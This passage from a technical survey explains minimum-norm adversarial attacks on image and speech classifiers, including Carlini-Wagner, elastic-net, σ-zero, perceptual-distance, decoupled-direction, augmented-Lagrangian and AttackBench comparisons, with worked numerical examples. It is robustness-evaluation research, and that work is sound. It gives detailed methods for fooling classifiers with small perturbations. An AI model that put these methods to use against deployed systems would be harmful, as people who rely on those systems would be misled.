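The printed formula omits the absolute value, so it would not penalise large negative changes. τ starts at 1. If every change ends up below τ, the attacker multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from the solution just found; otherwise the search ends. To choose c, the attacker starts with a very low value and doubles it until the attack succeeds.

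In the linear example, where the margin is 2 − 3δ₁ − 4δ₂, the smallest L∞ perturbation changes both pixels by 2/7, or 0.286. After eleven reductions τ is 0.314, and an adversarial example still exists with both changes below τ, but none exists at the next value, 0.282. The largest change in the result is therefore at most 10% above the minimum.

For random targets, Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack had an average distance of 0.16 on MNIST, 0.013 on CIFAR-10 and 0.006 on ImageNet. The iterative gradient sign method, a close relative of projected gradient descent, averaged 0.19, 0.014 and 0.01. Carlini and Wagner say their attacks found closer adversarial examples for every distance and dataset, but the iterative method did better on the easiest CIFAR-10 targets, averaging 0.0078 against their 0.0092.

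They also say that they can give an ImageNet image any label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel. This changes each value by 1/255, or 0.0039, which fits their average of 0.004 for untargeted attacks. But their average of 0.006 for random targets suggests that many targeted attacks need a larger change.

### L0: freezing pixels

The number of changed pixels stays the same when one of them changes a little more, so the gradient of the L0 distance is zero wherever it exists. Carlini and Wagner therefore use their L2 attack to decide which pixels to leave alone:

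1. Run the L2 attack, changing only the pixels in an allowed set, which at first contains the whole image.
2. At the resulting adversarial example, multiply each pixel's change δᵢ by the gradient gᵢ of the loss. The product estimates how much that pixel contributed to lowering the loss.
3. Freeze the pixel that contributed least at its original value, and repeat until the L2 attack fails.

Taken literally, the published rule would freeze the most useful pixel, because it selects the pixel with the smallest gᵢ · δᵢ and useful changes have negative products. When κ = 0, the cut-off makes f flat past the boundary, so the attacker has to use the gradient of the margin itself.

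In the linear example, the L2 attack returns (0.24, 0.32). The change to the first pixel lowers the margin by 0.72 and the change to the second by 1.28, so the attacker freezes the first. The L2 attack then succeeds by changing the second pixel alone by 0.5. It fails if the second pixel is frozen too, so the resulting L0 distance is one pixel. Freezing the pixel with the smallest change, regardless of its gradient, is simpler but gave L0 distances 1.5 times as large in Carlini and Wagner's tests.

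Each run starts from the previous solution, which saves many iterations because freezing one more pixel usually alters the solution only slightly. The procedure is greedy and never unfreezes a pixel, so a smaller set of changed pixels may exist.

The main earlier method, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), instead starts with no changed pixels and adds the most influential ones, using the gradients of either the logits or the probabilities. The table gives the average number of changed pixels for random targets.

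| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, L0 | 16 | 13 | 410 |
| JSMA with logits | 56 | 58 | not feasible |
| JSMA with probabilities | 45 | 110 | not feasible |

All the attacks in the first two columns succeeded. JSMA searches over pairs of input values, and an ImageNet image has about 2³⁶ such pairs, so Carlini and Wagner counted it as failing on ImageNet without running it in full. Their own attack had to change more pixels on ImageNet than on MNIST (410 compared with 16), but a smaller share of the image (0.5% compared with 2%).

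### L1: setting small changes to exactly zero

L1 also favours perturbations that change few pixels, and unlike L0 it has a slope almost everywhere. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, add it to Carlini and Wagner's objective:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + β · ‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

Statisticians call this combination of L1 and squared L2 an elastic net. With β = 0, the penalty reduces to that of the L2 attack. The squared term adds almost nothing for a tiny change, so on its own it leaves many tiny changes in place. The L1 term adds β per unit of change, however small the change is, so the optimisation removes the least useful changes completely.

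Ordinary gradient steps rarely set a pixel's change to exactly zero, because the slope of the L1 term jumps from −β to β there and a step usually lands on one side or the other. Chen and colleagues instead use iterative shrinkage-thresholding. Each iteration takes a gradient step on only the loss and the squared distance, then adjusts each pixel separately. A pixel within β of its original value returns to it exactly. Any other pixel moves β closer to its original value, and the attacker clips the result to the valid range.

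Here is one such step for three pixels, with β = 0.05:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After the gradient step | 1.10 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| After shrinking by β | 1.05 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| After clipping | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The third pixel had changed by only 0.04, so it goes back to 0.50 and no longer counts as changed.

Chen and colleagues also tried the tanh change of variables with Adam. For random targets on MNIST, raising β from 0 to 0.01 only lowered the mean L1 distance from 22.5 to 22.3. The same change lowered it from 22.6 to 13.6 with shrinkage-thresholding. They attribute the small effect with Adam to gradient methods performing poorly on functions with kinks.

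But the comparison is less fair than it looks. In the standard algorithm the threshold is β times the step size, but Chen and colleagues use β alone. With their initial step size of 0.01, this makes the effective L1 weight 100 times the one in the objective. The tanh version used only the weight in the objective. At β = 0.01, its L1 term was about a twentieth of the squared L2 distance, so it could have had little influence with any optimiser.

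For their main experiments they set β to 0.001. From the successful images, they kept either the one with the smallest elastic-net distance or the one with the smallest L1 distance. The table gives mean distances for random targets, and every attack succeeded.

| Attack | MNIST, L1 | MNIST, L2 | ImageNet, L1 | ImageNet, L2 | ImageNet, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | 22.5 | 1.97 | 232 | 0.71 | 0.03 |
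| Elastic net, smallest elastic-net distance | 17.4 | 2.00 | 69 | 1.56 | 0.24 |
| Elastic net, smallest L1 distance | 14.1 | 2.21 | 41 | 1.60 | 0.29 |

On ImageNet, the last version reduced the L1 distance by 82%, but it more than doubled the L2 distance and made the largest single change about ten times bigger. The perturbations also transferred better between networks. On MNIST, with the best κ for each attack, 99% of those made on an undefended network fooled a defensively distilled one, compared with 88% for the L2 attack.

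### σ-zero: a smooth stand-in for L0

A small L1 distance does not guarantee that few values change. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, return to L0 and replace the count with a smooth approximation:

‖δ‖₀ ≈ Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

A change of 0.3 contributes 0.99 to this sum, one of 0.03 contributes 0.47, and one of 0.003 contributes 0.009. The slope at 0.03 is about 230 times as steep as at 0.3, so the approximation pushes small changes towards zero and hardly affects large ones.

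The attack is untargeted. It minimises the hinge on the logit margin plus this sum divided by the number of input values, which keeps the sparsity term between 0 and 1. The objective has no constant c to search for. The hinge usually dominates the gradient until the model misclassifies the input. After that, the hinge is flat and only the sparsity term contributes. Its gradient is tiny, but the attack rescales every gradient so that its largest entry in absolute value is 1, which keeps the steps large.

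The smooth sum alone would leave small changes to every input value, so after each step the attack sets all changes below a threshold to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises slightly whenever the current image fools the model, and falls slightly otherwise. Like Carlini's program, the attack keeps the best successful image it has found.

Cinà and colleagues compared it with several other attacks on 18 models, with 1,000 steps each. The table gives the median number of changed values for attacks including the elastic-net attack; the fast minimum-norm attack, which adjusts a norm limit as it runs; and the Brendel and Bethge attack, which starts from an image that already fools the model and moves along the decision boundary. Every attack listed always succeeded.

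| Attack | CIFAR-10, trained against L∞ attacks | CIFAR-10, trained against L1 attacks | ImageNet, undefended | Seconds per ImageNet image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic net | 90 | 800 | 460 | 4.1 |
| Fast minimum-norm | 26 | 52 | 12 | 0.7 |
| Brendel and Bethge | 16 | 34 | 7 | 232 |
| σ-zero | 11 | 32 | 5 | 1.2 |

The elastic-net attack does badly here partly because it minimises a different distance. The Brendel and Bethge attack nearly matches σ-zero but takes almost 200 times as long on ImageNet.

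These counts are not comparable with Carlini and Wagner's 410 pixels. Cinà and colleagues count a pixel's red, green and blue values separately, while Carlini and Wagner normally count a pixel once if any of its colours changes. Carlini and Wagner's ImageNet average is also for targeted attacks, which are harder than untargeted ones.

### Colour difference and deep features

None of the distances so far accounts for how people see. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2019), in *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*, show this with a patch of saturated green. They add random noise of up to 15 levels to its green values, then add the same noise to its blue values instead. The two perturbations have the same size under every p-norm, but only the noise in the green channel is visible.

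They replace the L2 term in Carlini and Wagner's objective with CIEDE2000, a formula that the International Commission on Illumination developed to predict how different two colours look. It first converts each pixel to lightness L, chroma C (roughly, colourfulness) and hue H, and then computes

ΔE = √[(ΔL/S_L)² + (ΔC/S_C)² + (ΔH/S_H)² + R · (ΔC/S_C) · (ΔH/S_H)]

The scaling factors S and the interaction factor R come from large studies of human colour vision and depend on the colours involved. Rony and colleagues give a rule of thumb that a difference below 1 is imperceptible, one between 1 and 2 is perceptible on close inspection, and one between 2 and 10 is perceptible at a glance. These thresholds apply to a pair of colours. To get a single figure for a whole image, Zhao and colleagues take the L2 norm of the differences at all its pixels.

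On 1,000 photographs, with nine values of c, the modified attack increased the mean L2 distance from 0.92 to 1.22 but cut the colour difference from 114 to 68. With only three values of c and 100 steps for each, the L2 distance doubled and the colour difference fell by just 6%. Zhao and colleagues expect the clearest benefit when κ is large and the perturbation would otherwise become noticeable. They do not claim that the perturbations are always much harder to see.

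Optimising CIEDE2000 takes a lot of computation. *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020) notes that the formula is not convex and does not correspond to a p-norm in any colour space, and uses the simpler CIELAB colour distance instead. Unlike L2 and L∞, CIEDE2000 has no simple rule for projecting an image onto a distance limit. A penalty avoids this projection because it requires only the formula's gradient.

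#### LPIPS

Colour difference compares images pixel by pixel, so it reflects little about shapes or textures. Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) compares the internal features that a neural network computes from the two images. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) found that such features match people's similarity judgements much better than older measures do.

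Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, pass both images through a convolutional network and normalise the outputs of each layer, so that no layer dominates because of its size or scale. They join the results into one long vector φ for each image and define the distance as

d(x, x + δ) = ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖₂

They built two attacks that look for the highest loss within a limit ε on this distance. The first imitates projected gradient descent. Finding its best step means solving a large system of equations that contains the derivatives of φ, and projecting back within the limit is hard because the allowed region is not convex. They could only approximate both operations. The second attack uses a penalty:

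maximise (max{Z(x + δ)ᵢ : i ≠ y} − Z(x + δ)ᵧ) − λ · max(d(x, x + δ) − ε, 0)

Here the weight λ multiplies the distance, and the attacker adjusts λ during the search. Laidlaw and colleagues found this attack by far the strongest at a given level of visibility. It reduced the accuracy of the most robust classifier they studied to 2.4% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

They also asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge seven kinds of adversarial perturbation, and LPIPS agreed well with their judgements. But LPIPS is itself a neural network, so an attacker who optimises against it may find visible changes that have a small LPIPS distance.

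### Fooling speech recognition

The same approach works on sound. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked DeepSpeech, a network that transcribes speech, and tried to make it output a phrase of their choice. The input is a list of sound samples, 16,000 per second. They measure the loudness of a signal by its largest sample, in decibels, and compare the perturbation with the recording:

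dB(x) = maxᵢ 20 · log₁₀|xᵢ| and dBₓ(δ) = dB(δ) − dB(x)

The printed formula is missing the absolute value. Because the measure depends only on the largest sample, it is the L∞ distance on a logarithmic scale, relative to the loudest point of the recording. At −20 dB, the perturbation's peak is a tenth of the recording's.

A transcription also needs a different loss. Fifty times a second, DeepSpeech outputs a probability for each letter, for a space and for a blank. To turn a sequence of these symbols into text, a decoder merges repeated symbols and then removes the blanks, so "a, a, b, blank, blank, b" becomes "abb". Many sequences give the same phrase. The connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss is the negative logarithm of their total probability:

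CTC loss = −log Σ_π Πᵢ P(πᵢ at frame i)

The sum covers every sequence π that reduces to the target phrase.

Penalising loudness directly would cause the same oscillation as penalising L∞ does for images, so Carlini and Wagner minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · (CTC loss) under a fixed loudness limit. Whenever Adam finds a successful perturbation, they lower the limit and continue, until it finds no more.

They tried ten wrong phrases for each of 100 recordings, and counted an attack as successful only if the transcription matched the phrase exactly. All the attacks succeeded, with an average distortion of −31 dB, meaning that the perturbation's peak was 2.8% of the recording's. For 95% of the attacks, the distortion was between −15 and −45 dB, or from 18% down to 0.6% of the recording's peak. Each attack took about an hour on one graphics card, or a few minutes apiece when ten ran at once.

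The CTC loss has the same drawback as cross-entropy. If the network already outputs "ABCX" and the target is "ABCD", making the A more certain still lowers the loss. Carlini and Wagner therefore added a second stage, which takes the symbol sequence from the first result and applies a hinge loss to each frame. The hinge has no further effect once the right symbol scores highest. (The printed formula has its sign reversed.) Each frame also gets its own c, because some characters are harder to produce than others. This lowered the average distortion to −38 dB, or 1.3% of the peak, but the attack then works reliably only against a greedy decoder, which picks the likeliest symbol in each frame. A decoder that considers several sequences at once often returns a phrase that is close to the target but not identical.

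With the original loss, they also made music transcribe as speech, with perturbations averaging −20 dB. None of their examples still worked after being played through a loudspeaker and recorded again. They describe the perturbations as nearly inaudible and invite readers to listen, but report no listening test.

### Small norms and what people notice

An extremely small L∞ distance guarantees that people will not notice a perturbation, since nobody can see a change of one level in 255. Otherwise, norms are a poor guide to what people notice. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that rotating an image slightly is almost impossible to notice despite producing a large distance, and that removing a few important edges can alter what people see even when the measured distance is small. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attacks on MNIST are visible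 even though they change only about 16 pixels.

Tests with viewers support this criticism but differ on the alternative. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) concludes from viewers' ratings that p-norms are unsuitable and recommends objective measures of image quality instead. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) cautions against p-norms, structural similarity (a common measure of image quality) and distances based on deep networks. The last caution is hard to reconcile with Laidlaw and colleagues' results for LPIPS. However, the second paper concentrated on small changes, and a measure may separate obvious perturbations from faint ones without ranking the faint ones correctly. The same paper surveyed 32 others and found that 27 used p-norms in their attacks, half of them because earlier papers had done so.

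Perturbations with equal norms can look very different. An L1 distance of 4 on a CIFAR-10 image could mean changing four colour values from 0 to 1, or all 3,072 by 0.0013. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) limited the change to any single value in three L1 attacks while keeping the total budget fixed. Across 18 combinations of attack, dataset and undefended model, limits of at most 32 levels preserved a median of 97% of the original success rate and reduced the largest change by a median of 80%. Clipping a finished perturbation to the same limit worked much worse, by up to 88 percentage points, because the optimiser could not move the lost change to other pixels. Some of the limits also reduced the LPIPS distance on ImageNet, but Shirian and colleagues do not take this as evidence that people would fail to see the perturbations.

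## Methods that adapt or drop the penalty

A full search for c restarts the optimiser for each value and spends much of its time on values that are too small or too large. Later minimum-norm attacks need only one run per image. Some replace the penalty with a distance limit that changes during the run. Others keep the penalty and adjust its weight at every step.

### Replacing the weight with a radius

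The decoupled direction and norm attack of Rony and colleagues has no c. It uses the gradient only to choose the direction of the perturbation and sets the length according to whether the model is currently fooled. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy at the current image and scale it to length α.
2. Add this step to δ, so as to raise the correct class's loss in an untargeted attack or lower the target's loss in a targeted one.
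3. Multiply the radius ε by 0.95 if the current image fools the model, or by 1.05 if it does not.
4. Rescale δ to length ε, which puts it on a sphere around the original image, and clip the pixels to their valid range.

The radius starts at 1, and α falls from 1 to 0.01 along a cosine curve. The attack returns the shortest successful perturbation it has found.

In the linear example, where the margin is 2 − 3δ₁ − 4δ₂ and the shortest successful perturbation has length 0.4, the scaled gradient points in exactly the right direction from the start, so the attack only has to find the length. The radius grows to 1.05 and then shrinks by 5% a step until the attack first fails, at 0.396 on step 20. From then on, successes and failures alternate. Each pair of steps multiplies the radius by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so the successful lengths fall slowly from 0.416 to 0.4007 on step 51.

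In a deep network, the direction of the perturbation δ also has to change. Only the part of the gradient perpendicular to δ changes this direction, because the parallel part changes only the length of δ, which the rescaling undoes. At the closest adversarial example the gradient is parallel to δ, so δ stops changing direction.

Rony and colleagues chose to change the radius by 5% per step so that 100 steps would be enough to reach the smallest possible perturbation, a change of one level in a single pixel value. After 100 reductions, a radius that starts at 1 has shrunk to 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, which is small enough for rounding to leave only that change.

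Cross-entropy causes fewer problems here than in a weighted sum. It can grow without limit, but the attack never compares it with the distance. Its gradient can grow by orders of magnitude during an attack, but the scaling in step 1 removes this effect. However, scaling cannot restore a gradient that the computer has rounded to zero, as happened with the defended CIFAR-10 model of Croce and Hein.

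The table compares the attack with the full Carlini and Wagner search in untargeted attacks on 1,000 images per dataset. It gives the mean L2 distance and the total time on the same type of graphics card.

| Dataset | Full search | Decoupled, 100 steps | Decoupled, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.40 (857 s) | 1.46 (1.5 s) | 1.42 (15 s) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.154 (1,793 s) | 0.150 (4.7 s) | 0.148 (48 s) |
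| ImageNet | 0.47 (127,756 s) | 0.38 (594 s) | 0.36 (5,934 s) |

The full search found slightly smaller perturbations on MNIST. On ImageNet, 100 steps of the decoupled method produced smaller perturbations than the full search in less than 1/200 of the time, but failed on 0.4% of the images. With 300 steps, it succeeded on all of them.

DeepFool, an older and even faster method, treats the network as linear at each step, moves to the nearest class boundary and stops at the first success. It did surprisingly well on ImageNet, where its median distance was 0.27, compared with 0.32 for 100 steps of the decoupled attack, but it failed on 1.5% of the images. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, its mean distance was 1.49, more than twice the decoupled attack's 0.67.

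The decoupled attack is also fast enough for adversarial training. Rony and colleagues used it to train an MNIST model that kept 87.2% accuracy against L2 perturbations of up to 1.5, while a model from Mądry and colleagues kept 67.3%. The comparison favours Rony and colleagues' model, because Mądry and colleagues trained theirs against L∞ attacks.

### Extending the moving limit to other norms

Rescaling δ to a fixed length works well for L2 but poorly for sparse perturbations, because it keeps the attack from exploring nearby points. In *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) allow any perturbation of size up to ε and project only larger ones. For L0, the projection keeps the ε largest changes and sets the rest to zero.

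Their attack uses the logit margin instead of cross-entropy and estimates the first limit from the gradient. Until the attack first succeeds, it sets

ε = ‖δ‖ₚ + m / ‖∇m‖_q

Here q denotes the dual norm, which is L2 for L2, L1 for L∞ and L∞ for L1. The fraction is the distance to the boundary if the margin is linear. Once the attack has succeeded, it raises or lowers ε by a small percentage, much as the decoupled attack does, but the percentage shrinks during the run to damp the oscillation. After a success, the attack also caps ε at the smallest distance found so far.

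One iteration solves the linear example for three norms. The starting margin is 2, and its gradient is (−3, −4). A step of length 10 gives the point (6, 8) before projection.

| Norm | Estimated limit | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 2/5 = 0.4 | (0.24, 0.32) |
| L∞ | 2/7 = 0.286 | (0.286, 0.286) |
| L1 | 2/4 = 0.5 | (0, 0.5) |

All three points lie exactly on the boundary. A deep network needs more iterations because its gradient changes along the way.

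Pintor and colleagues tested the attack on seven MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, six of them defended, with 1,000 queries per run. Its advantage was clearest for L1, especially when each attack used the same settings for every image. With shared settings, its median L1 distance on the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues was 4.2, compared with 50 for the Brendel and Bethge attack and 226 for the fast adaptive boundary attack, which repeatedly projects the image onto a linear estimate of the decision boundary. When they tuned each attack separately for every image, the medians fell to 2.95, 5.81 and 3.08 respectively. Much of the gap therefore came from the other attacks' sensitivity to their settings.

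For L2, the fast minimum-norm and decoupled attacks performed about equally well. The fast minimum-norm attack came within 10% of its final distance in 100 queries or fewer for 43 of 56 combinations of model, norm and target type, and the slowest took 631 queries.

### Learning the weight during the attack

Both of these attacks rely on projections, which are hard to compute for distances such as CIEDE2000 and LPIPS. In *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, Rony and colleagues therefore kept the penalty but updated its weight at every step instead of searching for it.

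An augmented Lagrangian adds a curved penalty to the ordinary Lagrangian. Let y be the quantity that must become negative, in this case the difference-of-logits ratio with its sign reversed. The attack minimises the distance plus

P(y) = μy + μρy² + ρ²y³/6 for y ≥ 0

P(y) = μy / (1 − ρy) for y < 0

The multiplier μ is the slope of P on the decision boundary, where y = 0, and ρ controls how sharply the slope changes on either side. The slope is

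P′(y) = μ + 2μρy + ρ²y²/2 for y ≥ 0

P′(y) = μ / (1 − ρy)² for y < 0

Like the squared hinge, P is smooth, but its slope on the boundary is μ instead of zero, so it can balance the slope of the distance there. In the linear example with the squared distance and the margin as y, setting μ to the Lagrange multiplier, 0.16, puts the minimum exactly on the boundary for any positive ρ.

The method finds this multiplier by replacing μ with the slope P′(y) at the current point. The slope is greater than μ while the attack is failing, so μ rises, and smaller once the attack succeeds, so μ falls. The textbook version approximately minimises the whole sum before each update of μ. Rony and colleagues found this too slow and instead update μ and the perturbation together.

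#### One update in numbers

Suppose the logits are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct. Then y = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. The attack starts with μ = ρ = 1, so the slope is

P′(0.5) = 1 + 1 + 0.125 = 2.125

In a run of 1,000 steps, the attack moves μ only a tenth of the way to this value:

μ = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2.125 = 1.1125

With the new μ, the slope is 1.1125 + 1.1125 + 0.125 = 2.35. The attacker adds 2.35 times the gradient of y to the gradient of the distance and moves the image in the direction opposite to the sum. If the new image fools the model, with y = −0.5, the slope falls to 1.1125/1.5² = 0.494, and the next μ is 0.9 × 1.1125 + 0.1 × 0.494 = 1.051.

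Without the smoothing, μ would more than double at every step while y stayed at 0.5, going from 1 to 2.125, 4.375 and 8.875. Such spikes make the penalty outweigh the distance, which leads to a larger perturbation. For one MNIST image, smoothing reduced the final L2 distance from 2.13 to 1.71.

Every ten steps, the attack also multiplies ρ by 1.2 if it has not yet succeeded and y has fallen by less than 5%. The learning rate stays constant until the first success and then decays to a hundredth of its initial value.

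#### Results

Rony and colleagues compared 1,000 steps of this attack with Carlini and Wagner searches over nine values of c. The searches ran for 10,000 steps per value for L2 and 1,000 for the other distances. For each dataset, the table gives the geometric mean of the median distances for three models. Every attack succeeded except 0.17% of the L2 searches on ImageNet.

| Distance and dataset | Carlini and Wagner | Augmented Lagrangian |
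|---|---|---|
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| L2, ImageNet | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| CIEDE2000, CIFAR-10 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| CIEDE2000, ImageNet | 1.39 | 0.63 |
| LPIPS, CIFAR-10 | 0.0047 | 0.0060 |
| LPIPS, ImageNet | 0.0207 | 0.0113 |

The older method did better only for LPIPS on CIFAR-10. Even with early stopping, the L2 searches needed about 78,000 forward passes per image on CIFAR-10 and 67,000 on ImageNet.

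The new attack performs worse in short runs. On MNIST, its median L2 distance after 100 steps was 2.38, compared with 1.86 for the decoupled attack. After 1,000 steps, the new attack's median was 1.61.

While testing CIEDE2000, Rony and colleagues also found that Zhao and colleagues' code calculates this colour difference incorrectly and gives wrong gradients. The error could affect the colour differences that Zhao and colleagues report for their own attacks.

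### A game between the perturbation and the weight

*PDPGD* (Matyasko and Chau, 2021) also updates the weight during the attack, but describes the problem as a game between two players. One player changes the perturbation to lower the Lagrangian, and the other changes the weight to raise it. The weight therefore grows while the model still gives the correct class, which increases the first player's penalty for failing to change the class. The attack uses the logistic loss on the margin because, unlike the hinge, it has a gradient everywhere.

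For norms with kinks, a proximal step can replace the ordinary gradient step on the norm. It finds the best compromise between staying near the current point and reducing the norm. For L1, this is the shrinkage step of the elastic-net attack. For L∞, it lowers the largest changes to a common level. For example, a proximal step of strength 0.1 turns changes of 0.5 and 0.499 into 0.4495 each. This avoids the oscillation that Carlini and Wagner encountered with the L∞ norm.

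*MiniFool* (2025), an attack for physics data, still makes use of repeated minimisation. It measures changes relative to the uncertainty of each measurement, multiplied by an attack parameter. The attacker can repeat the minimisation with different values of this parameter to see how the classification score changes. If the uncertainties are poorly known, the parameter still gives a relative measure of robustness, but without a statistical meaning. The method takes more computation than many other attacks.

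### Comparing the attacks with equal budgets

Researchers who introduce an attack usually choose their own models, settings and number of steps. For AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 models, and 35 of these implementations on four ImageNet models. All the attacks were untargeted, with at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image.

A small example shows how to calculate their optimality score, which measures an attack against the best results in the benchmark. Suppose two attacks find these distances for four images that the model classifies correctly:

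| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Mean, capped at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.350 |
| Attack B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.375 |
| Best of both | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.325 |

The cap is the largest distance in the bottom row, the size at which the combined attacks have fooled the model on every image. The capped mean equals the area under the curve of accuracy against perturbation size, up to that cap. The score is the attack's saving relative to the cap, divided by the saving of the best combination:

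Score of A = (0.6 − 0.350) / (0.6 − 0.325) = 0.91

Score of B = (0.6 − 0.375) / (0.6 − 0.325) = 0.82

Attack A would have the same score if it had failed completely on the fourth image, because the cap treats all distances above 0.6 the same, so the success rate is still worth checking. The scores below are percentages, so A's score would be 91.

#### The leaders

The table lists the two highest-ranked attacks for each distance, with their average scores over the five CIFAR-10 models. APGD, by Croce and Hein, is projected gradient descent with automatic step sizes. Its targeted version tries several wrong classes and keeps the best result.

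| Distance | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero, 98.4 | Fast minimum-norm, 85.3 |
| L1 | Primal-dual proximal, 93.2 | APGD for L1, 90.9 |
| L2 | Decoupled, 92.9 | APGD, 92.9 |
| L∞ | Targeted APGD, 97.6 | APGD, 97.5 |

The same attacks lead on ImageNet except for L1, where APGD beats the primal-dual attack by 98.0 to 97.3. The primal-dual attack is much weaker for L0, scoring 39.3 on CIFAR-10, although Matyasko and Chau report that it outperforms the best existing attacks for that distance too. Some of the benchmark's developers also created σ-zero and the decoupled attack, but the benchmark is public and anyone can add an attack to it.

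Almost all the leading attacks normalise the gradient or use only its direction, so its length does not set the step size. None of the first-placed attacks uses a fixed step size, and only a few of the leaders use Adam or momentum. Carlini and Wagner's attack already has a form of normalisation, since Adam divides by the recent size of the gradient, but its learning rate does not shrink on a schedule. The benchmark did not test these features separately, so its results do not show how much each contributes.

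#### How Carlini and Wagner's attack did

Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack is among the five worst for that distance on CIFAR-10. The version in the ART library scored 62.5 and succeeded on 86.2% of the images. AdvLib's version has a similar average, but it scored 94.9 on one adversarially trained model and 0.6 on another, even though it succeeded on every image for both models.

Cinà and colleagues shortened the whole search to fit the 2,000 passes, so these scores do not measure the full attack. The shorter search particularly weakens the L∞ version, which must repeatedly lower its threshold τ as well as find c.

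The L2 attack did better. The appendix gives its scores for each model, which average as follows over the five CIFAR-10 models:

| Version | Average L2 score |
|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, AdvLib | 81.8 |
| Carlini and Wagner, Foolbox | 78.6 |
| Carlini and Wagner, CleverHans | 78.3 |
| Carlini and Wagner, ART | 69.4 |
| Carlini and Wagner, Torchattacks | 64.8 |
| Decoupled, Foolbox | 92.9 |

On the undefended model, AdvLib's version scored only two points less than the decoupled attack. On a model with a certified defence, which comes with a mathematical guarantee for small perturbations, it scored 58.2 and the decoupled attack scored 88.7. Even a drastically shortened search can therefore work well on an ordinary network, but it is a poor choice for testing an unusual defence.

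#### Differences between implementations

The choice of library can matter as much as the choice of attack. APGD's L1 score on CIFAR-10 was 90.9 with the original code but about 26 with ART. ART uses five random starts instead of one, so it exhausts the budget before trying smaller perturbations. On ImageNet, AdvLib's version of the L2 attack scored 95.9 and the original 36.2. AdvLib uses the difference-of-logits ratio by default, while the original uses cross-entropy.

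Rounding also makes a difference. AdvLib has two versions of the decoupled attack, one marked "NQ", presumably for "no quantisation". On one defended model, the NQ version scored 98.0 and the other 82.4.

Some of the published scores do not fit the formula. Torchattacks' version of APGD made only one forward pass per image on the undefended model and never computed a gradient. It succeeded on 5.2% of the images, presumably those that the model already gets wrong. Its score should be zero under the formula, but the appendix lists 66.2 for L2. The low scores are therefore less trustworthy than those of the top-scoring attacks, whose success rates are at or near 100%.

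### Searching over the distance limit

An attacker can also use a fixed-budget attack to look for the smallest perturbation by running it with several values of the limit ε. In AttackBench, the search doubles ε after a failure and halves it after a success until it has one value that fails and one that works, then bisects between them. The ten runs together may use up to 2,000 passes.

This resembles the search for c, but ε is easier to work with because it is measured in the same units as the answer, and any perturbation that works within one limit is also allowed within every larger one. This helps explain why APGD, which was designed for a fixed budget, ranks so well among minimum-norm attacks. In the augmented Lagrangian study, a targeted version of APGD with a binary search over ε achieved a median L2 distance of 0.38 on CIFAR-10 and 0.34 on ImageNet. The augmented Lagrangian attack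 achieved 0.38 and 0.35 with about a fifth of the passes.

Minimum-norm attacks can also be competitive at a single fixed limit on perturbation size. Pintor and colleagues compared the fast minimum-norm attack with projected gradient descent on two undefended ImageNet networks, allowing each attack 1,000 queries. On ResNet-18, the minimum-norm attack succeeded on 65.8% of the images within an L2 distance of 0.15, against 61.7% for projected gradient descent, and it also succeeded more often for L1 and L∞. On VGG-16, it succeeded more often for L1 and L2 and equally often for L∞.

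When an experiment uses only fixed limits on perturbation size, its results depend heavily on the limits chosen. *Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Korotkova and Katrutsa, 2025) studies attacks that avoid projection. At each step, a Frank-Wolfe method finds the point within the limit that minimises a linear approximation of the objective, then moves part of the way towards it. With an L1 limit, that point changes only one pixel value, so the perturbations are very sparse.

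Their largest L1 limit for CIFAR-10 was 64/255, or about 0.25. Ten Frank-Wolfe steps within this limit changed an average of 2.8 values and lowered a ResNet-56's accuracy from 94.4% to 92.1%, while projected gradient descent lowered it only to 94.2%. Rony and colleagues measured a median L1 distance of only 1.02 with the augmented Lagrangian attack on another undefended CIFAR-10 network. If ResNet-56 is similar, its accuracy stayed high not because it is robust but because the limit was too small for most images. A minimum-norm attack would have shown this in one run per image.

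### What a distance or a failed attack proves

The distance to the adversarial example an attack finds is only an upper bound on the distance to the closest one. Likewise, accuracy under an attack is an upper bound on accuracy under the best possible attack. Proving that no closer adversarial example exists requires ruling out every smaller perturbation, which exact methods can do for some small networks.

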